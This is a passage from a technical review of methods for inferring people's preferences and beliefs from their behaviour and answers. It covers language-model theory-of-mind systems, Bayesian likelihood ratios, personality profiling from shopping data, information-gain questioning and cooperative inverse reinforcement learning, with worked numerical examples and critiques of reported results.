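| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.3 |

Asking a language model directly was barely better than guessing when the agents were people. AutoToM uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals, and Bayesian inverse planning to weigh them. It did no better than guessing in two of the three tests. This is weak evidence against inverse planning, because AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models. Random guesses would have scored higher, so AutoToM probably failed to produce usable answers with those models.

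ROTE also predicted significantly better than behavioural cloning on the grid, although the cloning network had trained on about 45,000 steps by the same ten scripted agents. Jha and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as data-hungry too, but they didn't test it, so their results don't show how many fewer demonstrations ROTE needs than that method.

Another comparison, between ROTE and 25 people, found no significant difference in average accuracy, though this doesn't prove equal skill. ROTE did better on repetitive movements, while people were better at anticipating goals, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In one published example, the language model summarised a patrolling agent as exploring at random.

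After observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE also predicted that agent's next ten actions in a new grid more accurately than the other methods, without updating the programs. But a program doesn't specify an agent's preferences, because it doesn't rank outcomes. "Turn right at the door, take three steps and go in" predicts the woman's walk well. It doesn't predict whether she would still go if roadworks added three steps, unless the program includes a rule about distance.

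### Inferring a shopper's wishes from what she says

*Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model mainly for the likelihood. In its task, a shopper talks to an assistant in a virtual shop, and the assistant has to work out which of the displayed items she will eventually accept. If she agrees that the blue jeans are the right size but asks what else there is, she implies that something is wrong with them without saying what.

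One language model reduces each of her remarks to a short record of its intent and details, such as a request for other options. A manual check of a sample found 98.8% of these records correct. A second model, fine-tuned on similar dialogues, then calculates how probable each record would be if she wanted a particular item and if she didn't. For item i, the method multiplies the resulting ratios over the conversation:

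$$r_i = \prod_{t} \frac{P(\text{remark}_t \mid \text{she wants } i,\ \text{earlier remarks})}{P(\text{remark}_t \mid \text{she does not want } i,\ \text{earlier remarks})}$$

The assistant recommends the items with the highest ratios. Both hypotheses are about the same item, so any prior probability for that item cancels out. The prior therefore doesn't rank a popular jacket above an ugly one, and what the model has learned from text affects the ranking only through the likelihoods.

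The table shows how often the top recommendation was the right item in two collections of dialogues, one of which (SCREEN) is synthetic.

| Method | SIMMC 2.1 | SCREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.8% | 39.4% |
| Without the Bayesian step | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| Without choosing which part of the shop to show | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o, given similar dialogues as examples | 29.2% | 35.1% |

The Bayesian step added 5 to 7 points. Lin and colleagues tried replacing it with a direct instruction to infer the shopper's preferences. This did better than leaving the step out but worse than the full method. These tests don't separate the benefit of Bayes' rule from the benefit of fine-tuning the likelihood model. The advantage over GPT-4o was much smaller when each system could make five recommendations instead of one (58.6% against 55.5% on SIMMC 2.1).

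A language model can rank items well even if its probabilities are inaccurate. If the true likelihood ratio for each of five remarks is 1.5 and the model calculates 2, the combined odds are 32 to 1 instead of 7.6 to 1. The right item may still be at the top, but an assistant that relies on those odds would stop looking for evidence too early. Lin and colleagues checked whether the decision to change scenes was calibrated, and they acknowledge that the preference step inherits calibration problems from the language model.

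### A personality from 275 actions

In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a language model for all three jobs and also to assess how strong the evidence is. Their data came from 46 Amazon shoppers who had filled in questionnaires and averaged about 275 recorded actions each.

For each action, the language model summarises what the shopper did and which alternatives the page offered. It then proposes beliefs that would explain the choice, each of which has to cite the chosen option and a rejected one. A selection step reduces hundreds or thousands of these beliefs to at most 50 varied ones. From these, the model writes seven different accounts of what kind of person the shopper might be. Each account h gives a score s for a trait, and the final estimate also includes the published population average π:

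$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_h w_h s_h + \alpha\,\pi}{\sum_h w_h + \alpha}$$

This has the same form as the shrinkage estimate for learned priors, with α as the weight of the prior. If the accounts average 4.4, the population averages 3.4 and the two have equal weight, the estimate is 3.9. However, the weights w depend on the language model's ratings of how strong the evidence is, and nobody has measured whether those ratings are accurate. Seven accounts of the same 275 actions also provide no more evidence than one account does.

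The shoppers had answered 12 questions about their shopping attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5. The pipeline predicted their answers with a reported accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 71.9% when the model inferred all the answers directly from one account and 72.5% when it answered the questions one by one in the role of the shopper. Accuracy here means 100% minus a quarter of the average error, not the share of answers predicted correctly, so an average error of 0.94 points gives 76.6%. Answering 3 to every question would score 70% if the true answers were spread evenly from 1 to 5, and 80% if 40% of them were 3, 20% each were 2 and 4, and 10% each were 1 and 5. Chen and colleagues report no such baseline, and without one the 76.6% doesn't show that the pipeline learned anything about individuals.

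They do report baselines for personality, which they measured as five traits on the same scale.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| 3 for everybody | 1.022 |
| Language model, one account of the shopper | 0.945 |
| Published population averages for everybody | 0.836 |
| Full pipeline | 0.762 |
| These 46 shoppers' own averages for everybody | 0.662 |

The pipeline did better than the population averages, but worse than assigning every shopper the group's average score. Chen and colleagues call this group average an oracle because it uses the true answers, but a company could estimate it by surveying a few dozen customers, and it contains no information about any individual shopper.

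The pipeline's estimates had an average correlation of 0.10 with the shoppers' real scores (95% interval from −0.05 to 0.26). Because the interval includes zero, the estimates may not capture any of the differences between the shoppers' personalities. Each profile cost about $79 in computing, enough to pay a participant for five hours at the rate in Peng and colleagues' study of app screens.

Results were more encouraging in a test on later shopping sessions, where all 27 shoppers browsed at least one of the three product categories that the pipeline had ranked most likely for them. Prompting the same language model to reason step by step about the raw records succeeded for 24 shoppers, and predicting the most popular categories also succeeded for 24. The pipeline and step-by-step prompting both scored 0.567 on a measure that balances missed categories against wrongly predicted ones.

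### Why the predictions were too similar

Chen and colleagues found that their predictions varied less from shopper to shopper than the true scores did. This happens when a prior outweighs the individual's data. A learner with no data about anyone would give everyone the same estimate, and its estimates would spread out only as it gave more weight to each person's own data. In the earlier example, where the prior was worth 10 observations, the spread depends on the number of observations as follows.

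| Observations of each person | Weight on the person's own data | Spread of the estimates, compared with the real spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 71% |
| 90 | 90% | 95% |

Spread here means standard deviation. In this model, the last column is also the correlation between the estimates and the truth. A correlation of 0.10 therefore means a weight of only 1% on the person's own data, and the best estimates would barely differ between shoppers.

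A narrow spread is the right response to weak evidence, and it keeps the average error low. But the estimates then mostly describe the population, and they are least accurate for unusual people. The spread might also be narrow because the language model avoids extreme scores even when the evidence is strong. Giving the pipeline more sessions from each shopper could help to tell the two causes apart, because estimates limited by a lack of data should then spread out.

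### Stereotypes

A language model can also make the opposite mistake of drawing a strong conclusion from weak evidence. Chen and colleagues call this *persona bias*, for example interpreting every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Predictions from a single account of each shopper had a larger average error than the population averages, which ignore the shopper's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also report that these predictions ran in the wrong direction, with average correlations of −0.008 and −0.103 for two ways of questioning the model. Chance could explain both, since the first is practically zero and the second is about as far below zero as the pipeline's correlation is above it.

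Using seven accounts and the population averages reduced the error, but Chen and colleagues changed both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The combination didn't correct a bias common to all the accounts. Estimates of emotional stability still tended to be in the wrong direction.

A stereotype is harder to correct than an ordinary wrong prior if it also affects the likelihood. Suppose the model starts with even odds that a shopper is anxious, and treats each product comparison as 2 to 1 evidence of anxiety when it is no evidence either way. After ten comparisons, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and more comparisons make the error worse.

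### Tests of updating on a user's choices

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn a user's preferences over several interactions. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

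In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined Qiu and colleagues' models more closely. A simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model recommends a flight before seeing each choice. The user's preferences are four weights, for departure time, duration, stops and price, each with five possible values. That allows up to 625 combinations, but the four choices seen before the last recommendation have only 81 possible outcomes, so even a perfect learner often remains uncertain.

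Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the recommendations with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, focusing on a model with 9 billion parameters. Without extra training, the model's recommendations matched the program's about a third of the time, as random guesses would. The match rate rose to 69% when the model was trained on the users' true choices, and to 84% when it was trained on the program's recommendations instead. The program's recommendations are often wrong about the user, especially in early rounds, but they reflect what the evidence so far supports. Training on the true choices also rewards guesses that no evidence could justify, which may be why it helped less.

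The 84% measures the model's agreement with the program it was trained to imitate, not how often it predicted the user correctly. The trained models' predictions were also more decisive than the program's, so their stated probabilities would be a poor guide to how uncertain those predictions really were. Some of the simulated users liked high prices or extra stops, so assuming that everyone wants a cheap flight works badly for them, though it is a reasonable prior for real travellers.

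The researchers also estimated the models' internal beliefs about the user from activity in their middle layers. The model trained on true choices had more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. *BayesBench* (2026) found a similar gap in other multi-turn tasks, where models could identify relevant hidden facts but couldn't reliably use them to make calibrated predictions.

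Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence doesn't affect the conclusion. The two trained flight models met this condition. But in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), where language models judged a criminal case, weak evidence of guilt presented after strong evidence sharply reduced the probability of a conviction. If models made the same error when inferring preferences, an assistant would become less sure of a well-supported preference each time it saw another small sign of it.

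*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) also trains language models to imitate a Bayesian learner, in this case one that infers eight preferences about films. A model trained this way can only be as good as the learner it imitates. During development, changing the learner's temperature and the range of preferences it allowed raised the learner's success rate from 29% to 42%.

### The data that a few-shot count leaves out

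ROTE needs 20 steps from a new agent, but its language model had already learned from a huge amount of text and code. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that such training data contain many grid worlds and programs for agents in them. They say this to defend a comparison in which people, unlike ROTE, saw three extra demonstrations of each agent. ROTE's prior knowledge also matters in the comparison with behavioural cloning, whose network started with no knowledge of grids. Jha and colleagues also used a fifth of their test data to choose ROTE's settings.

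Many language models have also learned directly from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's behaviour, often as comparisons, and train the model to do what those people prefer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this method decisive in directing language models towards human objectives. A model that seems to infer a user's taste in answers from three examples may be relying on the tastes of the people whose judgements it was trained on.

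Whether to count these data depends on the question. A company that wants to serve a new customer can leave them out, because somebody else has already collected them. Break-even calculations like those for learned priors then need to include only the extra examples collected for the task, such as the dialogues that Lin and colleagues used for fine-tuning. But 20 steps understates how much data it takes to understand an agent from nothing, and the figure may not hold in a setting that people have rarely written about.

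## Choosing what to ask or observe

A good prior, whether from other customers or a language model, leaves less to learn about a new person. The rest has to come from the person, and the learners so far have mostly used whatever data they happened to get, which can be wasteful. In an earlier example, one choice with the far café moved further away revealed about as much about the strength of the woman's preference as 24 ordinary walks. A learner that can choose its questions, or when to watch, should look for similarly informative choices.

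### Information gain

The usual measure of how much a learner still doesn't know is *entropy*, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible preference profile. Its unit is the bit. Suppose 1,024 profiles are equally likely, such as all the combinations of ten yes-or-no preferences. The entropy is then 10 bits, because it takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 profiles to one. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

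$$I = H(\text{preferences}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(\text{preferences} \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

A learner that chooses questions this way repeats one cycle:

1. It starts from its current probability for each profile.
2. For every question it could ask, it works out how probable each answer is and how much entropy would remain after that answer.
3. It asks the question with the largest expected drop.
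4. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and starts again.

With 1,024 possible profiles, the best yes-or-no question is one whose answer would be yes for half of them. A perfectly reliable answer gives 1 bit of information, so the learner needs at least ten answers to identify the person's profile.

But people make mistakes, and if one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits. The learner then needs about 19 answers, or a few more to be nearly certain. Badly chosen questions increase the number far more. The answer to "Are you exactly profile 417?" gives about 0.01 bits even if it is reliable, because it is almost sure to be no. Asking about the profiles one by one would take about 512 questions on average.

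If a prior has already cut the uncertainty to 4 bits, for example by leaving only 16 plausible profiles, about eight noisy answers are enough instead of 19. Without that prior, better questions could not bring the number below 19, because that figure already assumes the best possible question every time.

### When choosing changes the rate

Choosing questions carefully makes little difference if most of the available questions are good. Suppose each question splits the 1,024 profiles into two random halves and the answers are reliable. After 15 questions, there is only about a 3% chance that any wrong profile still fits all the answers. Ten perfectly chosen questions would identify the right profile, so careful choice reduces the number of questions by a third.

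Choosing questions reduces the number needed much more if the 1,024 profiles are possible limits on how many extra steps the woman would walk for better coffee. The learner can ask "Would you walk 300 extra steps?" or use any other number. Asking about the middle of the remaining range each time finds her limit in ten questions. Asking about numbers in random order takes about 680 on average, because the learner has to ask about the numbers on both sides of her limit. Choosing improves the rate of learning here, because the remaining range halves with every chosen question but shrinks only in proportion to 1/n after n random ones.

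This advantage disappears at fine precision if she answers by the noisy-choice rule. Close to her limit she hardly cares either way, so her answers are nearly random. The error then falls as 1/√n even with the best questions. Choosing well only changes the constant, though it can change it a lot. Measuring her gain of 8 units from the far café to within about 0.3 took 31,000 ordinary walks. If the learner roughly knows the gain and asks about a far café 8 steps further away than the real one, her answer could go either way, and about 42 answers give the same accuracy.

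Choosing where to watch can also make an unmeasurable preference measurable, as the footbridge did for the coffee lover and the park lover.

### Comparisons that people can answer

Most work on choosing questions for reward learning uses comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) generated pairs of simulated driving manoeuvres and asked people which they preferred. They point out that people often find it hard to demonstrate what they want when a robot arm has many joints or a driving manoeuvre is aggressive, or even to say how much reward an action deserves. But a comparison between two options gives at most 1 bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient for this reason, and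 combine comparisons with demonstrations.

Sadigh and colleagues chose the question expected to remove the most *volume*. After an answer, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis. The volume removed is the total weight lost, before the learner rescales the weights to add up to one. In their driving tests, this method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new manoeuvres to ask about.

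*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in this measure. If the two options are identical, every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. The question gets the highest possible score because it removes half the total weight, but the learner learns nothing because the hypotheses' relative weights stay the same.

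| Question about 1,024 profiles | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Even split, one answer in ten wrong | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Even split, reliable answers | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Singles out one profile, reliable answers | 0.002 | 0.01 bits |

Volume removal had worked in earlier studies partly by luck, because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a reasonable one before it found the useless one.

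Information gain avoids the problem, as one can see by writing it another way:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{preferences}}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preferences})\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be of her answer, given her preferences. The best question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can give easily.

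Bıyık and colleagues use the example of a robot learning how fast its user would like it to move. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be her favourite. Asking her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but she can't tell the two speeds apart. Asking about 2 and 8 also splits the range in half and is much easier to answer. If each metre per second away from her favourite lowers her utility by 1 unit and β = 1, the first question gives about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.76.

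In four simulated environments, with 100 random reward functions in each, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal, and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. In a study with people, 15 participants judged simulated driving and throwing, and 12 judged a real robot arm reaching for things. Each answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in mixed order, and rated the information-gain questions easier. Afterwards, participants in the two simulated tasks preferred the behaviour based on their answers to those questions. This test is better than most in this field because it doesn't require knowing a participant's true reward function.

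Offering "about equal" as a third answer also helps. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested in simulation, someone who finds two options equally good picks this answer 46% of the time, while someone who prefers one by 4 units picks it 4% of the time. The answer is thus evidence of indifference, and it spares people from guessing. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when "about equal" was available.

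The learner also has to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's value exceeds its penalty. Their proof that this rule is optimal compares stopping only with asking a fixed list of further questions. A learner that picks its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes gain by continuing, so the rule can stop slightly too early. For example, "Do you drink coffee at all?" may not be worth asking by itself, but its answer can make the next question worth more than any question available now.

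### Exploring an unknown environment

These methods assume that the learner knows what each option involves. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) drop that assumption in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, an agent must choose between four paths that lead to different objects, one of which is a treasure. An expert tells it which path to take but not why. She might like the treasure best but recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. To interpret her advice, the agent has to walk the paths to find out how hard each one is.

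Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an interval for how wrong its estimate of each reward could be, which narrows as the agent visits a situation more often. It then plans the next round of exploration to narrow the intervals that matter most, ignoring behaviour that the data have already shown to be far from the best. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors, at most the smaller of

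$$\frac{H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^4 S A}{\Delta^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{prev}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions and steps. Δ is the smallest margin by which a best action beats a worse one, and ε_prev is the learner's bound on its error one round before it stops. (The error ε here is the value lost by acting on the wrong reward, so the formula is not directly comparable with Metelli and colleagues' bound.)

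The first bound, the worst-case guarantee, equals Lindner and colleagues' bound for a learner that samples every situation equally often in a simulator. Careful exploration therefore makes the simulator unnecessary but doesn't improve the worst-case rate. The second bound depends on the problem. If the rounds are short, ε_prev is only a little larger than ε, so the two nearly cancel, and a stricter accuracy target hardly raises the number of samples. This rate is better than 1/ε² only if bad actions are clearly worse than good ones. As the margin Δ approaches zero, the second bound becomes useless.

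In simulations, Lindner and colleagues counted how many samples it took for a plan based on the inferred reward to close at least 60% of the gap between the worst possible plan and the best.

| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple version | AceIRL, full version | Simulator, uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
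| Chain | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Gridworld | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |
| Random environments | 22 | 23 | 21 | 22 |

The full version saved 40% and 51% of the samples in the first two environments, where an agent that moves at random takes a long time to reach the far end of a path. In the last two, every situation was easy to reach, so there were no samples to save. The simple version goes wherever its uncertainty is greatest, even if a visit would not reduce it, and on Four Paths it did worse than moving at random. The full version also lost most of its advantage on Four Paths when it updated its plan every 200 episodes instead of every 50 (16,160 samples).

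The largest savings are in the last column, where a learner that can ask about any situation directly needs less than a fifth as many samples on the first two problems as one that has to reach it first. With people, hypothetical questions give part of this access, since the woman can say which coffee she would choose if both cafés were next door. But every sample in these experiments came with a recommendation from an expert who never made a mistake, and no real person would give 10,000 recommendations.

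### Questions for a new user

An assistant can realistically ask a new user roughly five questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to choose them in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. In their tests, each task has 15 criteria on which users may differ, such as how formal or detailed an explanation should be. Each user cares about only two to four of these, so a question about a randomly chosen criterion will usually get the reply "no strong preference".

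A model can learn to ask good questions by trial and error. It asks five questions, another model writes an answer for the user, and a judge scores the result. Bose and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of questions. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million ordered sequences of five, and a single score at the end doesn't show which question helped.

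They instead separate the two problems. The learner first studies complete profiles from many people and learns which preferences go together. For a new person, it only applies Bayes' rule, so each answer also changes its predictions about criteria it has not asked about. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, the learner predicts that they want formal definitions and asks about those next. The number of profiles needed grows polynomially with the number of criteria and does not depend on how many questions the learner later asks.

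The argument for the exponential claim explains why one common way of training is inefficient, but it doesn't prove that every method based on final outcomes must be inefficient. It rests on counting sequences and on general results about reinforcement learning, and it leaves part of the formula for the number of trials unspecified. A method that generalises between similar sequences need not try them all. It could also learn the correlations from the answers it collects along the way, which a method trained only on the final score makes little use of.

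The experiments used simulated users, with five questions for each. A score of 0 means the response suited the user no better than one written with no information about her, and 100 means it suited her as well as one written from her full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
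| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Correlations learned from profiles | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions as the new method to match its results in mathematics, and 7 times as many in medicine. In the other two domains, reinforcement learning with 15 questions still did worse than the new method with one. But this comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because in three of the four domains reinforcement learning did worse than the average profile, which requires no questions. With five questions, the new method scored about 5 points higher than the average profile.

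Choosing the questions contributed very little of that. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones, and random selection came within 0.01 of the best strategy on the judge's five-point scale in every domain. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between preferences instead, asking questions barely improved on the average profile. This fits the example of the random halves, because most questions are good enough when each answer is informative about many other preferences.

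Learning the correlations also takes data. The learner was trained on 80 problems with 50 users each, or 4,000 complete profiles per domain. Collecting that many profiles from real people, at 15 answers each, would take 60,000 answers. Even if five questions worked as well as 15 for every later user, which the table shows they do not, it would take 6,000 users to save that many answers.

Asking can also leave the user worse off. Bose and colleagues cite a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which 29% of language models' attempts to ask about preferences produced a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

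### Letting people correct the inferences

A choice doesn't show which difference between the options mattered. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* may want an emotional film, dislike parodies or prefer older films. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), the learner states its interpretation in plain language after each choice, and the person can correct it.

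A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour. Another model represents every option as 4,096 numbers, and the method finds a direction among those numbers for each dimension. This gives a small set of shared features, like the basis rewards of earlier sections but named from the start. After each choice, the person sees the three dimensions on which the options differed most, each with a statement about her taste, such as that she loves highly emotional films. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its grade on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The learner turns these corrections into a prior for the person's weights.

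Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in the percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly.

| Change to the learner | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding corrections by affirming or removing | +4.5 | −0.7 |
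| Adding corrections by re-grading | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The loss of 0.7 points could be due to chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. Corrections helped most after the first few choices and less as more choices came in, as expected with any prior. A standard statistical method was also used to find the ten dimensions that vary most among the options, without naming them. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did. So for films, names alone didn't improve the predictions, though they did make corrections possible.

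In both domains, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections. The group who affirmed or removed statements about films also preferred it, although their corrections did not improve accuracy. People's approval of a description of themselves is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices.

The study also doesn't show that correcting inferences is the best use of a person's time, because it compared each group's corrections only with the same people's 20 choices alone. The effort of reading and judging three statements after every choice might instead have produced ten or twenty more choices. The experiment fixed its pairs in advance, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave choosing them adaptively to future work.

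### When the person is teaching

A person who knows that someone is trying to learn her preferences can choose what to show them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. She can benefit from doing something she wouldn't do for its own sake, because a robot that understands her preferences will serve her better later.

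Suppose the far café has a branch five steps beyond it. The woman would normally stop at the far café whether she values its coffee 10 units more than the near café's or only 4 more, so an ordinary walk there favours 10 over 4 by just 1.13 to 1. She could teach an assistant how strong her preference is by walking to the branch if the value is 10 and stopping at the far café if it is 4. If she picks the walk that fits her preference nine times in ten, and the assistant knows this, one walk to the branch favours 10 over 4 by 9 to 1, which is as much evidence as 18 ordinary walks provide.

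An assistant can go badly wrong by mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson. Suppose the value is 10, but she is just getting coffee and goes to the nearer shop. An assistant that expects lessons assumes she would have gone further if she cared more, so it favours a value of 4 by 9 to 1. After three ordinary walks, it favours the wrong value by 729 to 1. The opposite mistake does much less damage. If she walks to the distant branch to teach, an assistant that treats this as an ordinary, noisy choice still shifts towards 10, by 1.13 to 1. It learns little from her lesson but isn't misled, so it is safer to assume ordinary behaviour unless there is evidence of teaching.

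People can also steer a learner through their answers. Katt and Kaski, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), simulated users who scored a system's suggestions to move its estimate in the right direction instead of reporting their true scores. When users understood the system, it found the best option with much smaller losses than it did with honest scores. When they were wrong about its starting assumptions, it performed poorly. In a second simulation, users chose which items to label as liked or disliked. The system learned much more slowly when they labelled their favourite and items that just missed being good enough than it did from randomly chosen labels, even though the first approach seems a sensible way to teach. These results are preliminary and involve no real participants, but they suggest that telling people how a system learns could help as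 much as asking several extra questions.

### Tired people and wrong models

The calculation of 19 answers assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question. But people get tired, and if their error rate rises from 10% to 25%, each answer provides 0.19 bits of information instead of 0.53. A learner that still assumes a 10% error rate will also overweight the later answers, multiplying its odds by 9 for each one when it should multiply them by 3. Repeating a question doesn't help if the person misunderstands it the same way every time. In Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, the penalty for asking a question can rise with the number of similar questions a person has seen, which makes the learner stop sooner, but someone still has to estimate how quickly people tire.

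Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately it models people's answers. A wrong model does more harm when the learner also uses it to choose questions, because the learner may never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. This happened to Swamy and colleagues' robot, which never tried to merge.

The woman who may not have noticed the near café is an example. An observer who is certain that she knows both cafés expects to gain no information from asking "Did you know there is a café on the left?", and so will never ask it, however many times she turns right. An observer who allows a 10% chance that she doesn't know about the near one expects to gain 0.47 bits from the question before the first walk. After ten identical walks, that chance has risen to 44% and the expected gain to 0.99 bits, just under the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question.

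Asking a few questions at random helps guard against this kind of misplaced certainty, and doing so had almost no downside in Bose and colleagues' tests. But these questions can only come from the list the designers wrote. If that list doesn't cover text labels for a screen reader, neither random nor carefully chosen questions will reveal that a user needs them, but an open question such as "Is there anything else that matters to you?" might.
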